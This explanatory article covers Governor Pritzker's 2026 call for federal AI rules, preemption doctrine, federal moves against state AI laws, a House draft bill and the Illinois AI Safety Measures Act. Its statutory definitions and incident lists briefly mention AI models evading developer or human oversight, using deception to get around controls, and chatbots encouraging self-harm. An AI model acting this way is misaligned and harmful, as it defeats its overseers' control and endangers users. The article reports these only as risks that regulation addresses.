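# JB Pritzker's November 2026 call for federal AI regulation

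## The call, and how state and federal AI law fit together

On 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker published "Fighting for Illinois: The Day One Agenda", a list of about 200 things he wanted the new Congress to do. The list included a federal framework for digital privacy, artificial intelligence (AI) safety and data centers. Pritzker wanted any federal action to build on what Illinois and other states have already done, not override it, according to WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026).

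Most of the agenda concerned issues other than AI. The State of Illinois' press release *Gov. Pritzker Releases "Fighting for Illinois"* (2026) puts wages, healthcare and the cost of living first. It mentions AI in a sentence that renews older requests for Congress to "implement AI guardrails," end the war in Iran and write abortion rights into law.

### The governor and the limits of the office

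Pritzker, a Democrat and an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, has governed Illinois since January 2019 and had just won a third term. *Pritzker unveils 'Day One' agenda for Congress* (Miller, 2026), a post on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax, quotes an NBC News report that described him as "looking toward a potential run" for president in 2028. He had spent millions of dollars on contested races in the midterms, including $1 million for Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who challenged Governor Greg Abbott of Texas. At the launch, a reporter asked whether the agenda was really a program for the next Democratic president. Pritzker replied that it was about the next six months, and he would not say when he would announce a decision on 2028. The agenda could serve both purposes. NBC noted that, despite its title, its recommendations could apply to every state.

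As governor, Pritzker has no formal part in making federal law, but he can ask Congress to act and argue from experience, because state agencies carry out many federal programs. In the months before the election, he had his deputy governors and agencies review federal cuts and rule changes and identify how Congress should respond. He also has allies in Washington. Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois joined him at the launch in a park on Chicago's West Side, as did his lieutenant governor, Juliana Stratton, who had just won the state's other Senate seat.

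Pritzker can act on AI within Illinois. In July 2026 he signed the Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, which places safety duties on the largest AI developers. In September he created an Illinois AI Cabinet by executive order, as Miller (2026) reported in *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*. The cabinet is a panel of experts from law, ethics, academia and other fields that advises the state on AI-related incidents and on safeguards for public infrastructure. A governor can set up an advisory body by himself, but the duties on AI companies required an act of the state legislature, and Congress can preempt that act.

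### Who regulated AI in late 2026

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI when Pritzker made his request. Federal law applied to AI mostly through older statutes Congress had written for other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about an AI product. A bank that turns down a loan has to give the applicant its reasons, even if an algorithm made the decision. These laws cover the use of AI in particular industries but do not address the dangers of powerful general-purpose models as such. The White House had settled in September 2026 for a voluntary accord with the leading companies on those dangers.

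Illinois was the third state to pass a law on the most advanced AI models, after New York and California. Other state rules cover chatbots or the use of AI in settings such as schools and therapy, and the trade groups that worry about conflicting state laws are concerned about these rules too. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, told Capitol News Illinois that strong federal regulation of catastrophic risk would be better than 50 different state laws. In his view, states had acted because the federal government was taking no meaningful steps.

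Four terms recur in these laws and in the argument about them.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. State laws identify such models mainly by the computing power used to train them, because this is easier to measure than ability.

The *developer* is the company that trains the model. A hospital that uses the model to draft letters is not its developer, nor is a small firm that builds an app on it. The laws on frontier models put their duties on developers because developers can change the model or hold it back before anyone else has it.

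*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure many people, or destroy property on a very large scale. An obvious example is an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. The term excludes many complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or bad medical advice to one patient, even when the harm to the person affected is serious.

In a *third-party audit*, an independent body checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan. Illinois was the first state to require one every year. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, says these audits cover the safety practices around frontier models. Like a financial audit, this kind of audit compares what a company does with what it promised to do, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak plan could pass.

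### Preemption

Pritzker's condition is that federal action should not override state law. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The doctrine comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it.

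The clause gives the federal government no new powers, as the workers' rights group A Better Balance explains in *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017). It only settles which law prevails when a valid federal law and a state law conflict. Overriding a state law therefore requires a federal law based on a power the Constitution grants elsewhere. For AI companies, that would most likely be Congress's power over interstate commerce. A voluntary accord between the White House and a group of companies is not a law, so it does not override state law.

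The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two ways Congress can preempt state law. The simpler is *express preemption*, in which Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a given matter, and courts decide how far the wording reaches. Some statutes broadly bar state laws "related to" a subject. Others bar only state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, so a state can still copy the federal rule and enforce it.

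*Implied preemption* needs no such clause. A court infers from the structure and purpose of a federal law that Congress meant to displace state law, and it can do so on several grounds:

- Federal regulation may be so thorough that it fills the whole field. Locomotive equipment is an example. In 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia rule on firebox doors and a Wisconsin rule on cab curtains, although no federal rule dealt with either item.
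- A company may find it impossible to obey both laws. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion in 2011 about makers of generic drugs. State law required them to strengthen a warning label, and federal law did not let them change the label on their own.
- The state law may stand in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve, even though a company could obey both.

In all these cases the courts treat the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone". Traditionally, they have also applied a *presumption against preemption*, under which a judge does not read a federal law as displacing state law unless Congress clearly meant it to. The Supreme Court has applied the presumption unevenly in recent decades, and in 2016 it held that the presumption no longer applies where a statute contains an express preemption clause. If Congress passes an AI law with a vaguely worded clause on state rules,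 Illinois therefore cannot count on the courts to interpret the clause in its favor.

Congress can also include a savings clause, which limits a federal statute's preemptive effect by making clear that certain categories of state law survive (Duke University, 2022).

The argument over how much state law Congress should preempt is much older than AI. Supporters of broad preemption say that companies selling the same product in every state would otherwise face overlapping or conflicting rules. They also cite the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can try out different policies, that state lawmakers are closer to the voters, and that state courts compensate injured people in cases that federal regulators failed to foresee.

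### Floors and ceilings

A federal standard can restrict state regulation to different degrees. A *federal floor* sets minimum requirements for every state but allows stricter state rules. A *federal ceiling* bars states from setting stricter or different rules.

The federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour since 2009, is a floor, and states may require more, as the legal and policy website PolicyRisk notes in its account of preemption. Illinois has required $15 since January 2025, so employers there have to pay the higher rate. A state that set a $5 minimum could not excuse employers covered by federal law from paying $7.25.

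Car safety provides an example of a ceiling. In the 1980s the federal government required carmakers to phase in automatic protection for people in the front seats, but deliberately let them choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices. Alexis Geier, who was injured in a 1987 Honda without an airbag, sued the company under District of Columbia law, arguing that the car should have had one. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her because a local duty to install airbags would have taken away the choice that federal regulators had meant to give carmakers. Local law therefore could not require more of Honda on this point than the federal minimum.

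*Geier* also shows that a savings clause may not be enough to keep a federal standard a floor. The federal car safety statute had an express preemption clause, which the Court found did not cover suits like Geier's, and a savings clause for such suits. She still lost, because the Court held that ordinary conflict preemption applied. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress has to account for courts finding implied preemption outside the terms of the clause it wrote.

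Under a federal floor, an AI developer would have to meet the federal standard everywhere and the stricter Illinois duties as well. A ceiling would remove whatever Illinois requires beyond the federal standard. If that standard were weak, a ceiling could leave developers with fewer duties than they had before Congress acted, which a floor could not do. Pritzker's wording suggests he wants a floor. Congress could also combine the two, for example by setting a ceiling for frontier-model testing and including a savings clause for state chatbot laws.

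### The Congress he was addressing

Pritzker addressed his agenda to the incoming Congress, and on 4 November nobody yet knew how large its majorities would be. By 4 December, Democrats had won 260 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, according to Commander (2026), *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*. The 260th came from southern Minnesota, where the Democrat won by 317 votes after a recount. No party has held so large a House majority since Democrats won 267 seats in 1990, according to Lee (2026), *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Two of the 435 seats, both in Louisiana, were still open because no candidate won a majority in either race in November. Skinner (2026), *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, gives 12 December as the date of the runoffs.

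The Democratic caucus will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including those of two independents, Angus King of Maine and Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Democrats took nine seats from Republicans, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. The Alaska result came last, on 17 November (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). Donald Trump carried eight of these nine states in 2024.

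The 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the date the Constitution sets unless Congress picks another. House Democrats plan to start work that day, according to Democratic Whip Katherine Clark's *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar* (2026). Until then, Republicans control both chambers. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill the new majority passes.

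## May 2025 to June 2026: Washington tries to stop state AI laws

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill. They needed no Democratic votes to pass it because they were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the bill.

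The moratorium would have covered much more than chatbots and frontier models. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) explains that it would have stopped states from restricting the design, performance, documentation or civil liability of AI systems. The moratorium's definition of AI included any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation that influences or replaces a human decision. A bank's credit-scoring program could qualify. States could still have passed laws "facilitating" AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

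The bill offered no federal standard to replace the state laws. Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul and 39 other attorneys general, from both parties, objected to this in a letter to Congress on 16 May. *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2025) warns that the moratorium would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level." That was an overstatement, because older federal laws on consumer fraud and lending would still have applied.

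In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz of Texas tied the pause to money from the federal Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said the revised text would let the Commerce Department threaten a state's entire share. Although the bill set no standard, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended it as "a single national standard" that would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws."

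Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that several Republicans thought their own states had useful AI laws and disliked the risk to the internet grants. Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and applied it to states that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington, offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium three days later, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

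The only vote to keep the moratorium came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring. Even Cruz voted to delete his own provision, so fewer senators opposed any limit on state laws than the count suggests. The governors of California, New York and Illinois signed their frontier-model laws after the vote, and a ten-year ban would have blocked enforcement of all three.

### The defense bill and a second letter

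In autumn 2025, press reports suggested that lawmakers might attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, which makes it a convenient place to add proposals that have trouble passing on their own.

On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the ban. Raoul signed again, and so did Republicans from states such as Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee. According to *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2025), the attorneys general cited chatbots that had reinforced users' delusions, held inappropriate conversations with children and encouraged self-harm, as well as phone scams in which criminals use AI to pose as a grandchild in trouble. They asked congressional leaders to work with them on federal protections instead. Congress left the ban out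 of the defense bill.

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general pressed more directly for federal rules, urging Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Meanwhile, the White House was preparing to act without Congress. On 19 November 2025, six days before the second letter, the AI news site Transformer published a leaked draft of an executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the draft would have withheld broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

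### The December 2025 order

Trump signed the final order on 11 December 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and tells federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress passes one. It contains these instructions:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows any other legal ground the Attorney General finds.
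- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to cover laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- By the same date, Commerce had to declare states with laws on the list ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants, including a binding promise by the state not to enforce its AI law.
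- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also by 11 March, had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that change what AI models produce.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to start considering a national disclosure standard within 90 days of the Commerce list. Such a standard could preempt conflicting state rules.
- Two White House advisers had to write a recommendation to Congress for a national law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

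The order names only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act against "algorithmic discrimination." The act required companies to guard against AI systems treating protected groups unfairly when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. According to the order, compliance could force a model to give false answers. The order's wording on disclosure could also cover frontier-model laws, because those laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

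The order's exemptions for state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI restrict only what the advisers may recommend to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law. But the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*.

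The order binds federal agencies and leaves every state law in force. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, replied that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," but that Congress could. The administration therefore had to win in court, find an agency with the power to preempt state laws, or persuade states that the grants were worth more than their AI laws.

### The administration's case and the replies from Illinois

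The order says that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" hurts start-ups most. Trump also argued that state rules could make the United States lose its race with China for AI superiority.

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai that S&P Global Market Intelligence cited. Such a count includes laws on very different subjects, and it does not measure the cost of compliance or show that the laws conflict.

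Pritzker's office called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach," according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*. A spokesperson called the threat to broadband money "reckless" and said Illinois would keep taking bipartisan steps to make AI safe. Pritzker and Raoul each said they were reviewing the order before deciding what to do.

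State lawmakers were defending existing laws. Bob Morgan, a Democratic state representative, had sponsored a ban on licensed professionals using AI for psychotherapy after learning that some online counseling patients had unknowingly been talking to chatbots. He said he would not let Trump or technology executives decide whether the state protected families from "predatory AI therapists" or from health insurers that use AI to deny care. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who had sponsored protections for performers against digital copies of their work and likeness, saw the order as proof of the industry's influence over Trump.

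Among Illinois laws, an amendment to the state's human rights act was the closest to what the order complained about in Colorado. From January 2026, the amendment barred employers from using AI in hiring and promotion in ways that discriminate by race, religion, sex or age.

State Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, said that Illinois "will not be bullied." But he also accepted that a uniform federal framework suited some AI questions, while others should remain with the states.

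### Lawsuits and money under the order

Federal agencies missed all three of the 11 March deadlines. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had not published its list of state laws or its broadband conditions, and that the FTC had not issued its statement. The FCC's deadline depended on the Commerce list, so the late list also delayed the proposed disclosure standard.

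Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the Colorado law, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said the law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in results between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

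Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that after the department joined the lawsuit, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to suspend it. In May the state replaced the law's duties with a weaker requirement to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. Levy attributes the change partly to pressure from Jared Polis, the state's Democratic governor, and not to the federal lawsuit alone.

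In June, Levy wrote that the White House had given no indication that it would enforce the order by going to court against a state AI law or withholding money. The claim about going to court is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case unless that case is separate from the order. A private company had started the case, and the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force. The department also did not answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). But the department was asking a federal court to block Colorado's law, the only one the order had named.

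In August the Justice Department also supported xAI against Minnesota, which had banned "nudification" technology, software that produces fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in someone else's lawsuit. The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about laws that protect consumers and children.

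The FTC proposed its policy statement in the summer and took comments until 31 July. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was concerned about the "subversion of AI systems for ideological ends," News From The States reported. The commission argues that a company may deceive its customers if it distorts a model's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. A state law that compels such distortion would therefore conflict with the federal ban on deception. The FTC described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it creates such a conflict. Courts would still have to accept both that the state law requires deception and that Congress meant the older federal statute to override it.

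As of September 2026, Washington had not carried out its threat over broadband money. About $21 billion remained in the BEAD program. StateScoop reported that the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency directed some of it to homes and businesses still without service, but left non-deployment spending to separate guidance. That guidance was not coming right away, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). In November the Justice Department created another AI task force. Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) says it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and challenging state laws is not its stated purpose.

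Informal pressure had more visible effects than the formal steps, mainly in Republican states. In Utah, a bill modeled on the California and New York frontier AI laws stalled after the White House sent lawmakers a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. In Florida, the state House refused to advance DeSantis's proposals on chatbots, and its speaker cited Trump's wish for federal control. States still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some, including Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, passed chatbot laws.

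### The national policy framework and the House draft

The White House delivered the recommendation to Congress in its national policy framework, published in March 2026. The four-page list of priorities left the details to legislators. The administration asked Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with its approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Axios expected congressional Republicans to struggle to fit all of this into one bill that Democrats would also support.

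On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party supported the release. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, repeated the argument about China, warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft contained federal duties for developers.

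The heaviest duties would fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft sets at more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover dangers from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to the federal government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

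Private auditors would check every six months whether each large developer had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. Judging the plan would go further than the Illinois audit does. The auditors would need a license from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with $15 million at the time. The draft is looser than Illinois and New York law on incident reports, which both states require within 72 hours.

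A separate, voluntary program would let companies submit models for government testing. The draft would not require developers to get federal approval before releasing a model.

In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development means whatever a developer does before a model goes into use. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI. The draft would also preserve lawsuits over harmful products and general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy.

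Trahan's office called the effect on the Illinois, California and New York frontier laws "federalization," because similar duties would apply nationwide and state attorneys general could help enforce them. Roll Call pointed out that the bill's text does not distinguish between federalization and preemption. Illinois could enforce the federal rules but could not keep stricter ones on model development.

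The draft's preemption would cover the development of every AI model, but its new federal duties would apply only to frontier developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the example of a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. The draft would remove that duty and require no equivalent from start-ups. Supporters could call this relief for firms that pose little catastrophic risk, while opponents could object that the public would lose information with nothing to replace it.

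It would also be hard to separate rules on development from rules on use. A law requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is not human looks like a rule on use. If a state required a company to train the chatbot not to encourage self-harm, a court might treat that as a rule on development, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over such laws.

The preemption and the main safety and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The first audit would come within a year of enactment, so each large developer would face only four or five regular audits before the duties expired. Trahan's office described the expiry date for preemption as a way to make Congress revisit the question as the technology changed.

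### Why the draft met opposition

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, labor and civil society groups opposed it. Before the draft's release, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, had started advertising in Trahan's home state against preemption. The group's president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the floor that states had built into a federal ceiling. The labor federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption clause.

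House Democrats split within hours. Trahan thought a compromise with Republicans was necessary because the threats from AI were growing daily. The three leaders of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, refused to support the draft. They said in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

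Like Trahan, Lieu considered regulation urgent, but he told reporters that a bill needed agreement among members and outside groups. He said that the commission spoke only for itself and would propose its own framework to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, by the end of the year, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a much more sweeping measure, a public fund that would hold half of each major AI company and give the government seats on each company's board.

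Republicans criticized the draft for other reasons. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Guthrie's committee, not to Obernolte, for AI legislation. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group that generally supported the effort, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and feared for companies' trade secrets. Weaker audits might have won over some of these critics, but would have given Democrats even less reason to accept a limit on state laws.

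## July 2026: the Illinois AI Safety Measures Act

The Illinois legislature had already passed its own frontier-model bill when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June 2026. Pritzker signed it in Chicago on 6 July. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," he said before signing, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. He blamed their inaction on special interests that profit when the industry has no rules.

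### Rival bills and campaign money

On 9 and 10 April, state senators held online hearings on nearly 50 AI bills, as Schweikert reported in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*. The session's bills differed sharply on who should be liable when AI causes harm. Senator Rachel Ventura wanted to let people bring class actions against AI developers, and hoped the fear of lawsuits would make companies test their products more. Senator Bill Cunningham, one of the chamber's leaders, wanted to protect frontier developers from liability if they followed some light safety procedures, according to Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*.

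OpenAI backed Cunningham's bill. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection would have applied even when a model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another bill, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. According to Fortune, that bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

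AI companies and investors also spent money on the Illinois primaries of 17 March, with mixed results. Meta's political committee, Making Our Tomorrow, spent more than $560,000 on four candidates in state races, and only one, Paul Kendrick, won. Advocates told Transformer that the committee's real concern was votes on Pritzker's wider program, such as his social media proposals and a two-year pause in tax breaks for data centers, so the spending is weak evidence of what Meta wanted on frontier model regulation.

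Larger sums went to candidates for Congress. A Democratic super PAC spent $2.52 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean. Its money came from the investor Ron Conway and from Leading the Future, an industry group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jackson lost and Bean won. A rival group, Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor was Anthropic, filed plans to spend $1 million against Jackson. It dropped them after Illinois Democrats and the Congressional Black Caucus complained that the plans had become public on the day of a memorial for Jackson's father.

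Individual employees gave much less. Anthropic's staff contributed $11,200 to Illinois campaigns, nearly half of it in a single donation to Daniel Didech, who later sponsored the frontier bill in the House. People who listed Google on their filings gave more than $137,000, but $50,000 of that came from its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, who gave it to Rahm Emanuel's Chicago mayoral campaign committee.

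### Negotiations and votes

On 13 May, Senate Democrats announced a package of eight AI bills centered on Senate Bill 315, which became the Safety Measures Act. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a proposal about predatory loans, and an amendment later replaced its entire text, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier sponsored a version of a stricter bill by Didech, which Anthropic supported. That bill would also have required large AI companies to report incidents involving children and keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 after negotiations that produced "recommendations and red lines," as Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. The final law has no child protection provisions.

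OpenAI and Anthropic had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and both supported SB 315. For OpenAI, this was a change from its position in April, because SB 315 does not protect developers from lawsuits.

Republican doubts centered on the audit requirement. The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor. Senators then added rules on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, and postponed some duties from 2027 to 2028. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the amendments drew on requests from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, the pro-regulation nonprofit Secure AI and Anthropic, which is one of the companies the law regulates.

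The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, with only Republicans opposed. Six days later the House passed it 110 to 0, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

### Who the law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other major changes. Anyone who trains such a model is a *frontier developer*, regardless of company size.

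A *large frontier developer* also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates such as a parent company or a subsidiary. Dougherty's report on the signing applied the $500 million to the model's revenue, which would make the law much narrower. Under the law's wording, a phone maker with $2 billion in sales that trained a frontier model and gave it away would be a large frontier developer.

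Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, told senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. But only large frontier developers need an audit, so few start-ups would face one soon. Kudon also argued that $500 million would seem small as AI companies grew.

His concern about the computing threshold has more support in the text. When a developer modifies an existing model, the computing used to make the original also counts toward the threshold. A small firm that fine-tuned someone else's open frontier model might therefore qualify as a frontier developer, even though it had done little of the training. It would have to publish a short report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

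### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The act defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute to" harm on a very large scale. The risk has to come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model. The harm has to be either death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

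- It provides "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," or acts in this way to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

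Dougherty gives the property damage threshold as $1 million, but it is $1 billion in both the bill that the legislature sent to Pritzker and the signed law that the Illinois General Assembly published. A $1 million threshold would make it a very different law, because a fire in one expensive house can do that much damage.

At the signing, Didech said the harms were not theoretical, citing a mass shooting inspired by AI and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. Neither example clearly fits the definition. If a gunman takes ideas from a chatbot, the model has not helped with a weapon of mass destruction or acted on its own. A cyberattack on a water system would normally count only if the model had run it without meaningful human oversight and the possible harm was large enough.

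### What developers must publish and report

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, and how it reviews those decisions and protections before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the company's response to incidents, the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model produces). The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

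The company decides what to promise in its framework. The act sets no maximum level of risk, and no state official has to approve the framework or the release of a model. But once a framework is in force, a large frontier developer that fails to follow it breaks the law.

Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. A company can include all this in a system card, a technical document that many AI companies already publish with a new model.

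Large frontier developers must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries go only to the state and are exempt from public records requests.

All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act lists these incidents:

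- harm that results from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

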